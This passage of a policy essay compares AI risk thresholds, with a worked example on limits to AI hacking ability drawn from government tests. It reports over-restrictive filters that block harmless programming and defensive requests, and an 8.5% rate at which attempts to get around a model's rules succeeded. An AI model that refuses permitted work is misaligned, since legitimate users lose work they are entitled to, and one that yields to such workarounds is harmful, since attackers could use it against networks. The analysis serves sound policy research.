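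On the same day, several members urged people to talk about AI risk more carefully. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, a member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Google DeepMind has its own framework of thresholds. Members serve in a personal capacity, but if the panel ever compared thresholds, it would have to decide whether members should help write the entries for their own companies.

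### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs a separate assessment commissioned by the countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. He wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with 91 co-authors (Bengio, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They follow much the same rule as the UN panel and make no specific policy recommendations. They cover less than the UN panel does, assessing only general-purpose AI and concentrating on its risks.

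The report treats thresholds as one tool of risk management. It explains how developers tie safeguards to capability levels and records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. This gives readers a good idea of which limits exist, but the report does not estimate what a stricter or looser version of a given threshold would prevent or what it would cost.

The two international assessments agree on a great deal, but a government should not count them as two independent opinions, because they share a chair and the UN panel cites the safety report for some of its central points. One of these is that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel also borrows the report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late.

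### Panels close to lawmakers

The EU's scientific panel has much less freedom to choose its subjects, but it is closer to the people who can change a limit. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a panel of experts to support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's later rules allow up to 60 members. The experts must be independent of any AI provider, a stricter rule than the UN panel's. They help develop methods for evaluating models and advise on which ones belong in the "systemic risk" class.

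The panel can also act without being asked. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for the class. The Commission can then demand information and evaluate the model.

Issuing an alert counts as informing, because legislators have already set the standard and the experts report that a model seems to meet it. But Rudner's problem remains, because the panel must decide how strong its suspicion has to be before it issues one. A false alarm wastes a developer's time and money, and a missed risk may harm the public. Legislators made part of that judgement themselves by requiring only a "reason to suspect", which is a low bar.

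Before the Commission changed the 10²⁵ threshold, this panel could give it a small map showing which models thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would cover, what duties would follow, and which dangerous models each would miss. Whether advice on "classification" includes such a comparison is open to argument, but nothing in the article rules it out.

California's experts did compare thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom convened them in 2024, after vetoing a bill on frontier AI, and Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they distinguished four things on which a law could base its threshold:

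- the developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, such as the computation used in training
- the model's own properties, such as its results in risk evaluations
- its impact, such as the number of people who use it

They discussed practical differences, for example that a regulator can know the amount of computation early but can observe a model's impact only after release. General thresholds based on the developer's size seemed undesirable to them. They judged computation the best of the cost measures, though preferably combined with others, and found evaluation results and observed impact promising but hard to apply.

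This is the closest any of these panels has come to a map of AI limits, but it lacks what a map most needs, a comparison of stricter and looser limits. The group compared ways of measuring instead. A legislator could learn from the report why to count operations, but not what would change if the threshold moved from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. For the same reason, the report did not address how much risk Californians would accept under each option. It also ended in recommendations, as the Ariadne study of car policies did, but its mandate allowed this because Newsom had asked for advice.

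### Whether anyone has asked for a comparison

No government appears to have asked an AI panel to compare alternative limits. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Stubb and Støre published in September on the same day as the UN panel's brief, would have been a natural place to do so. In it, 22 leaders ask for thresholds without describing any and urge states to build on existing international mechanisms, but they do not mention the panel. The panel's brief, written by 40 experts, describes what went wrong that summer but does not discuss thresholds that might have prevented it.

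Proposals for designing an AI panel have focused on who should run it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the UN lead a broad, regular assessment while an independent group examined the risks of advanced AI in more depth. The present arrangement resembles that plan, though the resemblance may not be deliberate.

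In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, addresses a different gap. He argues that some institutions produce evidence for AI policy and a few have begun to synthesise it, but none builds agreement among researchers about it. He thinks NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, is the best candidate to do this, and he draws on the IPCC for ideas about how it might start. He also argues that disagreement among AI researchers need not prevent consensus.

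That objection matters less for a map than for a recommendation. Researchers who cannot agree on where to set a threshold might still agree on what share of test attacks a safeguard stopped. But the members of a conference would have to be clear about which kind of consensus they wanted. If they voted on the right threshold for hacking ability, they would be prescribing a limit with the authority of their field, and many of them work for the companies that would have to obey it.

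The UN panel could take up the question in two ways. First, it has said it plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. That brief could supply part of a map by showing what particular safeguards achieve, and the panel can write it without anyone's permission. Second, the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so governments could request a comparison of thresholds. If the panel's members chose the thresholds, critics could accuse them of steering the result. Governments could avoid this problem by naming the thresholds themselves, including the loosest that any of them favoured and the option of having no threshold. The panel would then only have to work out the consequences.

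The panel is due to present its first comprehensive report at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Before then, governments can question its members during updates that the panel gives up to twice a year. Requesting a comparison of risk limits at one of these updates would probably be too late for the 2027 report, since the research behind it would have to exist first, but the request could still show researchers which thresholds to study.

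## What a map of AI limits would contain, with a worked example

A panel could draw a small map of AI limits today, because testers, companies and economists have published enough to fill some of its entries. Researchers could use the empty entries to decide what to study next.

### The columns

Each row of the map covers one candidate limit. To use it, a reader needs six pieces of information:

- the goal, meaning what people want the limit to achieve
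- the candidate limit, in words exact enough that two testers would agree on whether a model has passed it
- how to measure it, including which test, how many attempts and who runs them
- what it requires, from whom and from what date
- what it costs, and who pays
- what is unknown, with "no estimate" wherever nobody has produced one

A panel can state the goal and any shared assumptions once, above the table. The cost column should list who bears each cost as well as the amount, because a safeguard that costs a developer very little may stop a hospital's security team from doing its job. The column of unknowns matters more than it does in a climate table, because an IPCC row usually summarises dozens or hundreds of scenarios, while an AI row may depend on ten runs of one test.

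### Four ways to state a limit

The same worry about a model can lead to limits expressed in different units. The examples of risk and harm in this table are invented.

| Limit stated in | Example | When people can check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training uses more than 10²⁵ operations | Before training starts | Weak guide to what the model can do |
| Capability | The model completes a simulated attack on a company's network | Once there is a model to test | Results depend on the test and on how hard the testers try |
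| Estimated risk | The model adds more than a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage | After someone has studied the model, its safeguards and its likely attackers | No agreed way to calculate it |
| Observed harm | Criminals have used models of this kind to shut down a hospital | After the damage | Too late for the first victims |

Further down the table, the limits come closer to what people fear and become harder to apply in time.

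To estimate the risk from a capability, someone has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, how often their attacks would succeed and how much damage those attacks would do. Even one of these steps can be very uncertain. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of the requests that tried to get around Astra's rules got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the true figure could be very different.

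Official assessments can avoid false precision by using words instead of numbers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it "highly likely" that AI tools will spread hacking ability to more governments and other groups. But this forecast covers the whole world, and a panel could not use it to work out how much difference a particular limit would make.

Observed harm is the most direct evidence, but any total depends on what people count. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI "incidents" and "hazards", and one of its entries, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), records only the launch of a model that might do damage. A rule such as "stop after ten incidents" would need to specify whether entries like this one count.

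If the limit in one row of a map is measured in operations and the limit in the next is measured in completed attacks, a reader can't tell which is stricter. A panel can use a single unit throughout, or give the date each limit first affected a real model.

### How many models a compute threshold would cover

Researchers have come closest to a finished column for compute. Every model above a threshold means work for its developer and for a regulator, so a panel would want to know how many there will be. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a forecast up to 2028. They used a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and worked in three steps:

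1. They projected how much computation the world will devote to AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, and an analysis of chip supply and spending suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which makes (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to train models that they then release. The rest goes to experiments and to running existing models.
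3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of it.

They also had to guess what share of each year's total goes to the largest model, and let that share vary between 5% and 50%. They ran the calculation many times to get a range for each threshold.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
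|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations (EU) | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations (California) | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | No estimate | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

Raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would roughly halve the number of models covered by 2028. The California experts' report had no such estimate. Either fixed threshold would cover more new models each year than the year before, while a threshold that rises with the largest training run would cover a steady number. The drawback for safety is that a rising threshold can stop covering a model because somebody else has trained a bigger one, even though the model is no less dangerous.

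The forecast has several weaknesses, most of which Kumar and Manning acknowledge. The database omits many smaller models, so the true counts are probably higher than the medians, and the weighting in the first step was subjective. The figures also differ from the number of models the EU would regulate, because some developers will release models only in China and a company that modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own. For a panel, the largest gap is that the forecast covers only the size of the models, not how many dangerous models each threshold would miss or what the duties would cost per model.

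### What a limit might cost the whole economy

Climate panels estimate costs with integrated assessment models, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one for AI. It has three modules. The first converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third converts that labour into economic output, part of which the economy reinvests in AI, so the cycle starts again.

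GATE solves for the saving and investment that a benevolent planner would choose to maximise a typical household's consumption, with later consumption discounted. A panel could limit training compute in the model, run it again and report the lost consumption as the cost of the limit, as Working Group III does for temperature limits. Somebody would first have to add a compute limit to GATE. The paper suggests extending the model to study labour rules, taxes and subsidies, but it does not mention a limit on compute.

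GATE's simplifications would affect the answer. It ignores the supply of training data and treats all progress in algorithms as one number. It leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, as well as new kinds of work that may appear as old ones disappear. In the model, workers who lose tasks to AI either all move smoothly to other work or all leave the labour force for good, so the truth probably lies between the two results. A single planner makes every decision, so the model has no rival companies racing each other, although such races are one of the main reasons people give for wanting limits.

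None of GATE's three modules represents misuse or accidents, so a limit in the model can only reduce consumption, and the best outcome is always the one with no limit. Readers of Working Group III's cost tables can compare them with separate estimates of the damage from warming, but no similar body of estimates exists for the harm that AI limits would prevent. Until one does, a panel that published only GATE's figures would be making a case against limits, even if it didn't mean to.

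GATE is also too broad for most decisions about a single model. Holding one model back for a few months would barely change a forecast of the whole economy, so smaller limits need more specific evidence.

### Three limits on hacking ability

Hacking has the most public test results of any AI ability. The example map is only an illustration. Nobody has proposed this set of limits, and the earlier objections about who selects the options apply to it too.

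The goal is to delay misuse while defenders repair their systems. Each limit applies to general release, which here means letting anyone use a model's full hacking ability. A developer may still release a version with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and may give the full version to vetted defenders. There are four rows:

- No limit: developers release what they like.
- Any run: no general release once a model has completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at least once.
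- Most runs: no general release once a model completes that attack in more than half of its runs.
- Critical: no general release once a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" that takes place on an imitation company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

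A model first passed the Any run limit in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A newer version of Mythos Preview crossed the Most runs limit a month later. It finished 6 of 10 runs in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The earlier Mythos Preview result came from a different version of the same model, so a limit like this has to apply to each version and not to a product name.

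OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after first saying that it could not rule that level out. A limit that applied in cases of doubt would therefore have taken effect on 7 August. Astra was also only the first of OpenAI's own models to be rated Critical, and another company's model may have reached that level earlier. Nobody appears to have published a rating of Anthropic's models under OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5, released in June, can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

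There is now some independent evidence that Astra is a large step beyond its predecessor. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run cost $168 with the newer Astra and $429 with the older one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI responders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. The result therefore doesn't prove that Astra meets OpenAI's definition, but it separates Astra from Sol far more clearly than the 32-step attack separates the two versions of Mythos Preview.

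### Whether the limits can be told apart

Ten runs per version are too few to establish a difference between three successes and six. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 of 10 it runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 of 10 from about 26% to 88%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

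Whether a model crosses the Most runs limit could therefore depend on luck. A model with a true success rate of 40% would finish at least six of ten runs about one time in six, and its developer would then have to hold it back. The Any run limit gets stricter the more often testers try. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of finishing at least one run in ten, and a 99% chance of finishing at least one in a hundred. Performance was still improving at AISI's ceiling of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, so a higher ceiling might have given an earlier date.

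These problems are cheap to fix. With 50 runs per model and the same success rates, the intervals would be about 18–45% and 45–74%, and would barely touch. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 50 runs at that price would cost about $4,250. A panel could also state the limit in average steps completed, which counts the progress made in failed runs. With either measure, the limit would have to specify the number of runs and the token budget.

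### How much time a limit could gain

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a limit on companies that keep theirs private can delay misuse only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The stronger one, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks and November 2025's Claude Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

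Adding 4 to 7 months to each date shows that the longest delay each limit was likely to gain would end between August and November 2026 for Any run, September and December 2026 for Most runs, and January and April 2027 for Critical. AISI warns that its estimate may not hold for abilities as new as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because the open-weight models it tested had only caught up with earlier abilities.

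A later evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, allows a check. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated it with AISI and found that it completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 runs. By the wording of the Any run limit, open-weight models had caught up in less than four months. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, and it never reached the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks where those models succeeded about half the time. Its average is much closer to that of Opus 4.6, which is five months older, a gap that fits AISI's range. Open-weight models appear to reach the Any run limit, which a single lucky run can trigger, sooner than the other limits.

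Other tests give different gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index that Epoch AI compiles from several benchmarks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the Israeli company A Security had planted in web applications, more than any of the five commercial models it was compared with. The magazine does not name Astra among the models tested, and finding planted flaws is easier than attacking an unfamiliar, well-defended network. The gap may have nearly closed for common weaknesses but remained wide for difficult ones.

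A limit would gain less time than this if it did not cover every leading company. By August, CAISI had counted four publicly released closed-weight models that could finish the 32-step attack in tests with their safeguards switched off. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the argument over restricted release no longer mattered because of the progress of open models. That goes too far if defenders can use a delay of a few months, and whether they can depends on what they have to repair.

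Abilities around the level of the 32-step attack threaten small, poorly protected networks. Their owners need to install updates, control who can log in and keep proper records, and nobody seems to have measured how many would do so in 4 to 7 months. The Critical level threatens well-defended browsers and operating systems, where a fairly small number of software makers have to find and fix unknown flaws. So the three limits would produce delays of similar length, but for different defenders. The strictest limit, Any run, would also delay everything that Critical delays.

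Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, through its programme Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in them. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Each fix took about two weeks on average, and finders usually wait up to 90 days before making a flaw public. A delay of 4 months therefore leaves time for one such period, and 7 months for two. Users then have to install the fixes, which can take much longer.

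Outsiders have questioned these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and objected to how few details Anthropic released. This may be partly because most of the reports were recent. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and could not reconcile its entries with the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. A panel should treat the repair figures as one company's account of its own programme.

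### What the 2026 restrictions cost

AI companies have published more about their restrictions than about what the restrictions cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. Its only cost figure is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. A developer that spent $100 million running its models under such monitoring would spend about another $20 million on the monitoring. OpenAI's staff also have to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

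OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, when it had put new security requirements in place. Most of this delay would not belong in the row for Critical, because it followed the Hugging Face incident and concerned training inside the company, while the limits in the example apply to release. The monitoring that OpenAI added for all use of Astra with tools does belong there, because OpenAI added it in response to doubt about the Critical level. OpenAI also warned that its checks can slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security work, but it did not say how often.

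Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. It deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, and later made them stricter, which caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. It has not published a false-alarm rate. Value the Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reports that the company promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, plus about $4 million for open-source security. The $100 million probably overstates the cost to Anthropic, because credits are valued at the price customers pay to use the model, not at what Anthropic spends to run it.

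Sudden restrictions can disrupt customers' work. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and did not restore general access to Fable 5 until 1 July. Steptoe, a law firm, pointed out that teams that had built their work around a single model had lost it without warning. A capability limit with a published test would give customers more notice. Neither source estimates the customers' losses.

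With the goal of delaying misuse, the public evidence gives this map:

| Limit on general release | First reached | What it would have held back | Longest likely delay | Known costs | No estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Does not apply | Nothing | None | None for developers | Extra attacks, and losses to their victims |
| Any run | April 2026 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and later models that finish a run | Until August–November 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic; most defenders wait | Lost sales; attacks prevented; basic repairs completed |
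| Most runs | May 2026 | The newer Mythos Preview, but not GPT-5.5 | Until September–December 2026 | No separate figures | The same, and which models really succeed more than half the time |
| Critical | September 2026 | Astra's full hacking ability | Until January–April 2027 | Monitoring at about 20% of the computation watched; interruptions for some users | Lost sales; attacks prevented; whether another company's model got there first |

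All three rows that set a limit require the same measures. Testers have to examine each new version, and the developer has to vet users, block dangerous requests in the public version and protect the model's files from theft. The gaps in the last column favor "No limit" most, because nobody has counted its victims.

The delays also stop protecting anyone once an open-weight model has the same ability as the closed models being held back. A limit with a fixed definition, such as Any run, would still apply to every later model. A panel could add versions of each limit that end when an open-weight model passes the same test, much as Kumar and Manning's rising threshold follows the largest training run.

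### The same limits with a different goal

Now suppose a government wants defenders to have the best models as quickly as possible. The limits, test results and dates stay the same, but the outcome that matters is how long defenders wait.

| Limit on general release | Defenders chosen by the developer | All other defenders |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Full access at release | Full access at release |
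| Any run | Mythos Preview from April 2026 | Wait for an open-weight equivalent, until August–November 2026 |
| Most runs | First version at release; newer one from May 2026 | First version at release; equivalent of the newer one by September–December 2026 |
| Critical | Astra's full ability from September 2026, for a small group at first | Every earlier model at release; equivalent of Astra by January–April 2027 |

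For most defenders, this table reverses the order of the limits. "No limit", which gained no delay in the earlier table, gives the fastest access in this one. The gap of 4 to 7 months between closed and open-weight models was the benefit of a limit in the earlier table but is a drawback here. A panel would have to report the extra attacks that the limits were supposed to prevent as a side effect of the looser options.

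The rows differ little for chosen defenders, who get the full model under all of them, so it matters a great deal who is chosen. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software is unlikely to be among the first. Such defenders may also care more about price than about having the strongest model. In a test by the company Vals, described in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of its objectives and DeepSeek's open-weight model 73%. An attempt cost $17–46 with the OpenAI model and $2–3 with DeepSeek.

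Mediafax also reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with Chinese technology firms that could not join, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic picked the participants, so they may have differed from other firms in ways that neither comparison accounts for. The study counted flaws disclosed, not flaws repaired.

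Repairs are the harder part. Testing Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in a previous version. Mozilla has staff who can do this, but some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. For them, quicker access to better models would mostly lengthen the list of flaws awaiting repair. If the government's aim is safer software, the map also needs to include money and staff for maintainers as an option alongside the four limits, and the panel would have to estimate how many more flaws maintainers could then fix each month.

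## Whether the argument carries over to AI

The map of hacking limits had no estimates of the attacks that each limit would prevent. Researchers may simply not have done that work yet, or AI may lack something that made climate limits possible to map. The argument for mapping AI thresholds depends on six premises, and each can fail separately:

1. Researchers can compare the limits in a common unit.
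2. They have models that link a limit to the measures it requires and the harm it prevents.
3. People other than the developers can estimate the costs.
4. Governments have stated their goals and proposed limits for a panel to map.
5. The map is still valid when people use it.
6. Some authority can act on it.

Climate research did not meet all six conditions when its own mapping began, so it is fairer to compare AI with the IPCC's earlier work than with the 1,202 scenarios in its sixth report. That earlier work consists of the 2001 report, which compared the cost of stabilising carbon dioxide at several levels from 450 to 750 ppm, and the "Bali Box" of 2007.

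### A common unit

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a power station or a lorry, and conversion factors let modellers add methane to the same total. AI capabilities have no common measure like this, and nobody can say how much hacking ability is equivalent to a given ability to advise on pathogens, or how much of either the world could withstand.

The harms are just as hard to add up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends that limits on AI take account of deaths, lower quality of life, threats to human rights, damaged property and financial losses. It suggests standard scales that sort each harm by size, such as up to 10 deaths, then 11 to 100. With such a scale, people can compare one attack with another, but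 they can't work out how many unfair refusals of credit are as bad as one death.

Legislators sometimes equate different harms anyway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Taken literally, that equates one death with $20 million in damage, although the legislators probably did not intend that exchange rate.

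Climate research had a common unit for greenhouse gases early, since the IPCC published conversion factors in its first report in 1990. The unit was not settled, though, as the factor for methane over 100 years was 21 then and is about 28 now. It also measures emissions rather than damage, and the "burning embers" diagram of 2001 had a separate bar for each kind of damage because no unit covered them all. Like climate panels, an AI panel needs only one unit for comparing limits on the same danger, such as months of delay in the hacking example. Such a map cannot show whether a limit on hacking matters more than one on biological advice, but climate maps don't show whether warming matters more than pandemics either.

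### From a limit to its consequences

Researchers are a long way from linking AI limits to harm. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling, reviewed the literature, and found no consensus on the best methods. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models should nevertheless use "state of the art" methods when they model risk.

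The paper compares two approaches. In Malcolm Murray and colleagues' approach, as applied to hacking, modellers estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They take starting values from past incidents, then ask experts how far an AI model with given test scores would raise each number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups each attempt 5 attacks a year, 4% of attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $80 million a year. If a new model raises the first three figures to 300 groups, 8 attempts and 6%, the total rises to $288 million, although none of the three has doubled. An entry in a map would show how much of the extra $208 million a given limit prevents.

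The alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those that influence it. Modellers can include defenders' countermeasures in it and calculate the probability that a threat exceeds a set level of risk.

The paper lists weaknesses in methods that several of its writers developed, which makes the list more convincing. Test scores show that a model has an ability, but not how often anyone would use it. Incident records rarely include whether AI helped. Few experts understand both AI and the danger in question, so some modellers have asked language models to play the experts, which means AI systems help to judge the risk from AI systems. Most calculations also treat the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has four steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, this assumption gives the whole attack about a 6% chance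 of success. But a model that is good at one step is usually good at the others, and if all four always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 50%.

The most damaging weakness for a map is incomplete coverage. Modellers can study only some of the ways harm might occur, so their totals are often lower bounds. Lower bounds may be good enough for choosing between two safeguards, but they are a poor basis for comparing limits because they understate what a strict limit would prevent and so favour looser ones. The totals also can't be checked against events, since the catastrophes have not happened.

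The workshop's participants leaned towards building several models instead of a single one. If the models give different amounts but rank the limits in the same order, a panel can still report the ranking. Suppose one model estimates that a loose limit prevents $2 billion of damage a year and a strict one $6 billion, while another estimates $20 billion and $60 billion. Both rank the strict limit first. But if the strict limit costs $10 billion a year, it is worth its cost only under the second model, so the panel would have to report both results.

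In 2001, climate researchers knew much more about the causes of warming than about its harm. They could check their physics against measured temperatures and use energy models to calculate what a limit required. Their estimates of harm relied heavily on judgement, and nobody could test a model of a 2°C world against a real one. Even mature models can be wrong about the near future. For example, 966 scenarios got coal use in 2025 wrong. AI researchers are behind where climate researchers were in 2001, mainly because they have so little evidence on what safeguards achieve.

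The participants liked the idea of a body like the IPCC, in which independent teams build the models and one panel combines their results. But they thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports had understated the pace of warming relative to the upper range of projections, although the paper gives no example. An AI body would face similar pressure from developers and from the governments that want them to succeed. Wide participation would make it more legitimate, but would also make agreement harder and give interested parties more chances to interfere. The UN's AI panel avoids part of this problem because governments do not approve its text. Its bigger problem is that there are hardly any models whose results it could combine.

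### Costs that outsiders can estimate

Energy modellers could work largely with public data, such as government statistics on fuel use and the prices of gas turbines. They still made large errors, since solar power became far cheaper than most of them had assumed, but they did not need the oil companies' cooperation. An AI panel would need the developers' help to estimate lost sales, delayed research and false alarms, and a developer that wants to avoid a limit has a reason to overstate them.

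Outsiders could do more than they have, because much of the burden falls on people outside the company. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 19 days in June, an economist could have surveyed customers about their losses. Researchers could send the same set of legitimate security questions to each public model and count the refusals, which would give a rough rate of false alarms without the developer's help. They can also estimate the cost of extra computation from cloud companies' prices.

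Some costs will remain unavailable without disclosure rules. At the workshop, some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend them. The same division of work could apply to costs. These participants also said that an organisation should not audit a developer it also sells services to, and that only trusted technical bodies should see the most sensitive details. They suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a remedy. Their model for sharing information was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to give data directly to regulators.

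Climate research met this premise fairly well from the beginning, but AI does not meet it yet. Legislators could quickly change that, since California and the EU already require developers to report serious incidents and could also ask for cost figures.

### Goals and candidate limits

Governments came closest to promising thresholds in May 2024. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from advanced AI would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this more boldly, saying that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk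 thresholds". The United States signed the statement, but China, which took part in the talks, did not.

The main follow-up was research. Schuett, Choi and colleagues worked with the OECD to survey 166 experts and hold a public consultation between August and October 2024. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), they wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Before the French summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* proposed that participants establish standard thresholds there and that each country commit to helping develop them.

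According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 marked a shift from safety to the adoption of AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for them. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts that the OECD and AISI brought experts together on 7 February to discuss thresholds. But nine months after Seoul, no proposal was under discussion, and the notice for that panel, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, describes an ongoing conversation about whether thresholds could be useful at all.

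No shared thresholds appear to have followed. The final declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, did not mention frontier AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Companies did somewhat better on a separate promise, made in Seoul, to publish their own safety frameworks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil-society tracker that judged that six of the 16 companies had fully met their commitments by the Paris summit, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. A year later, IAPS still counted several companies without a framework.

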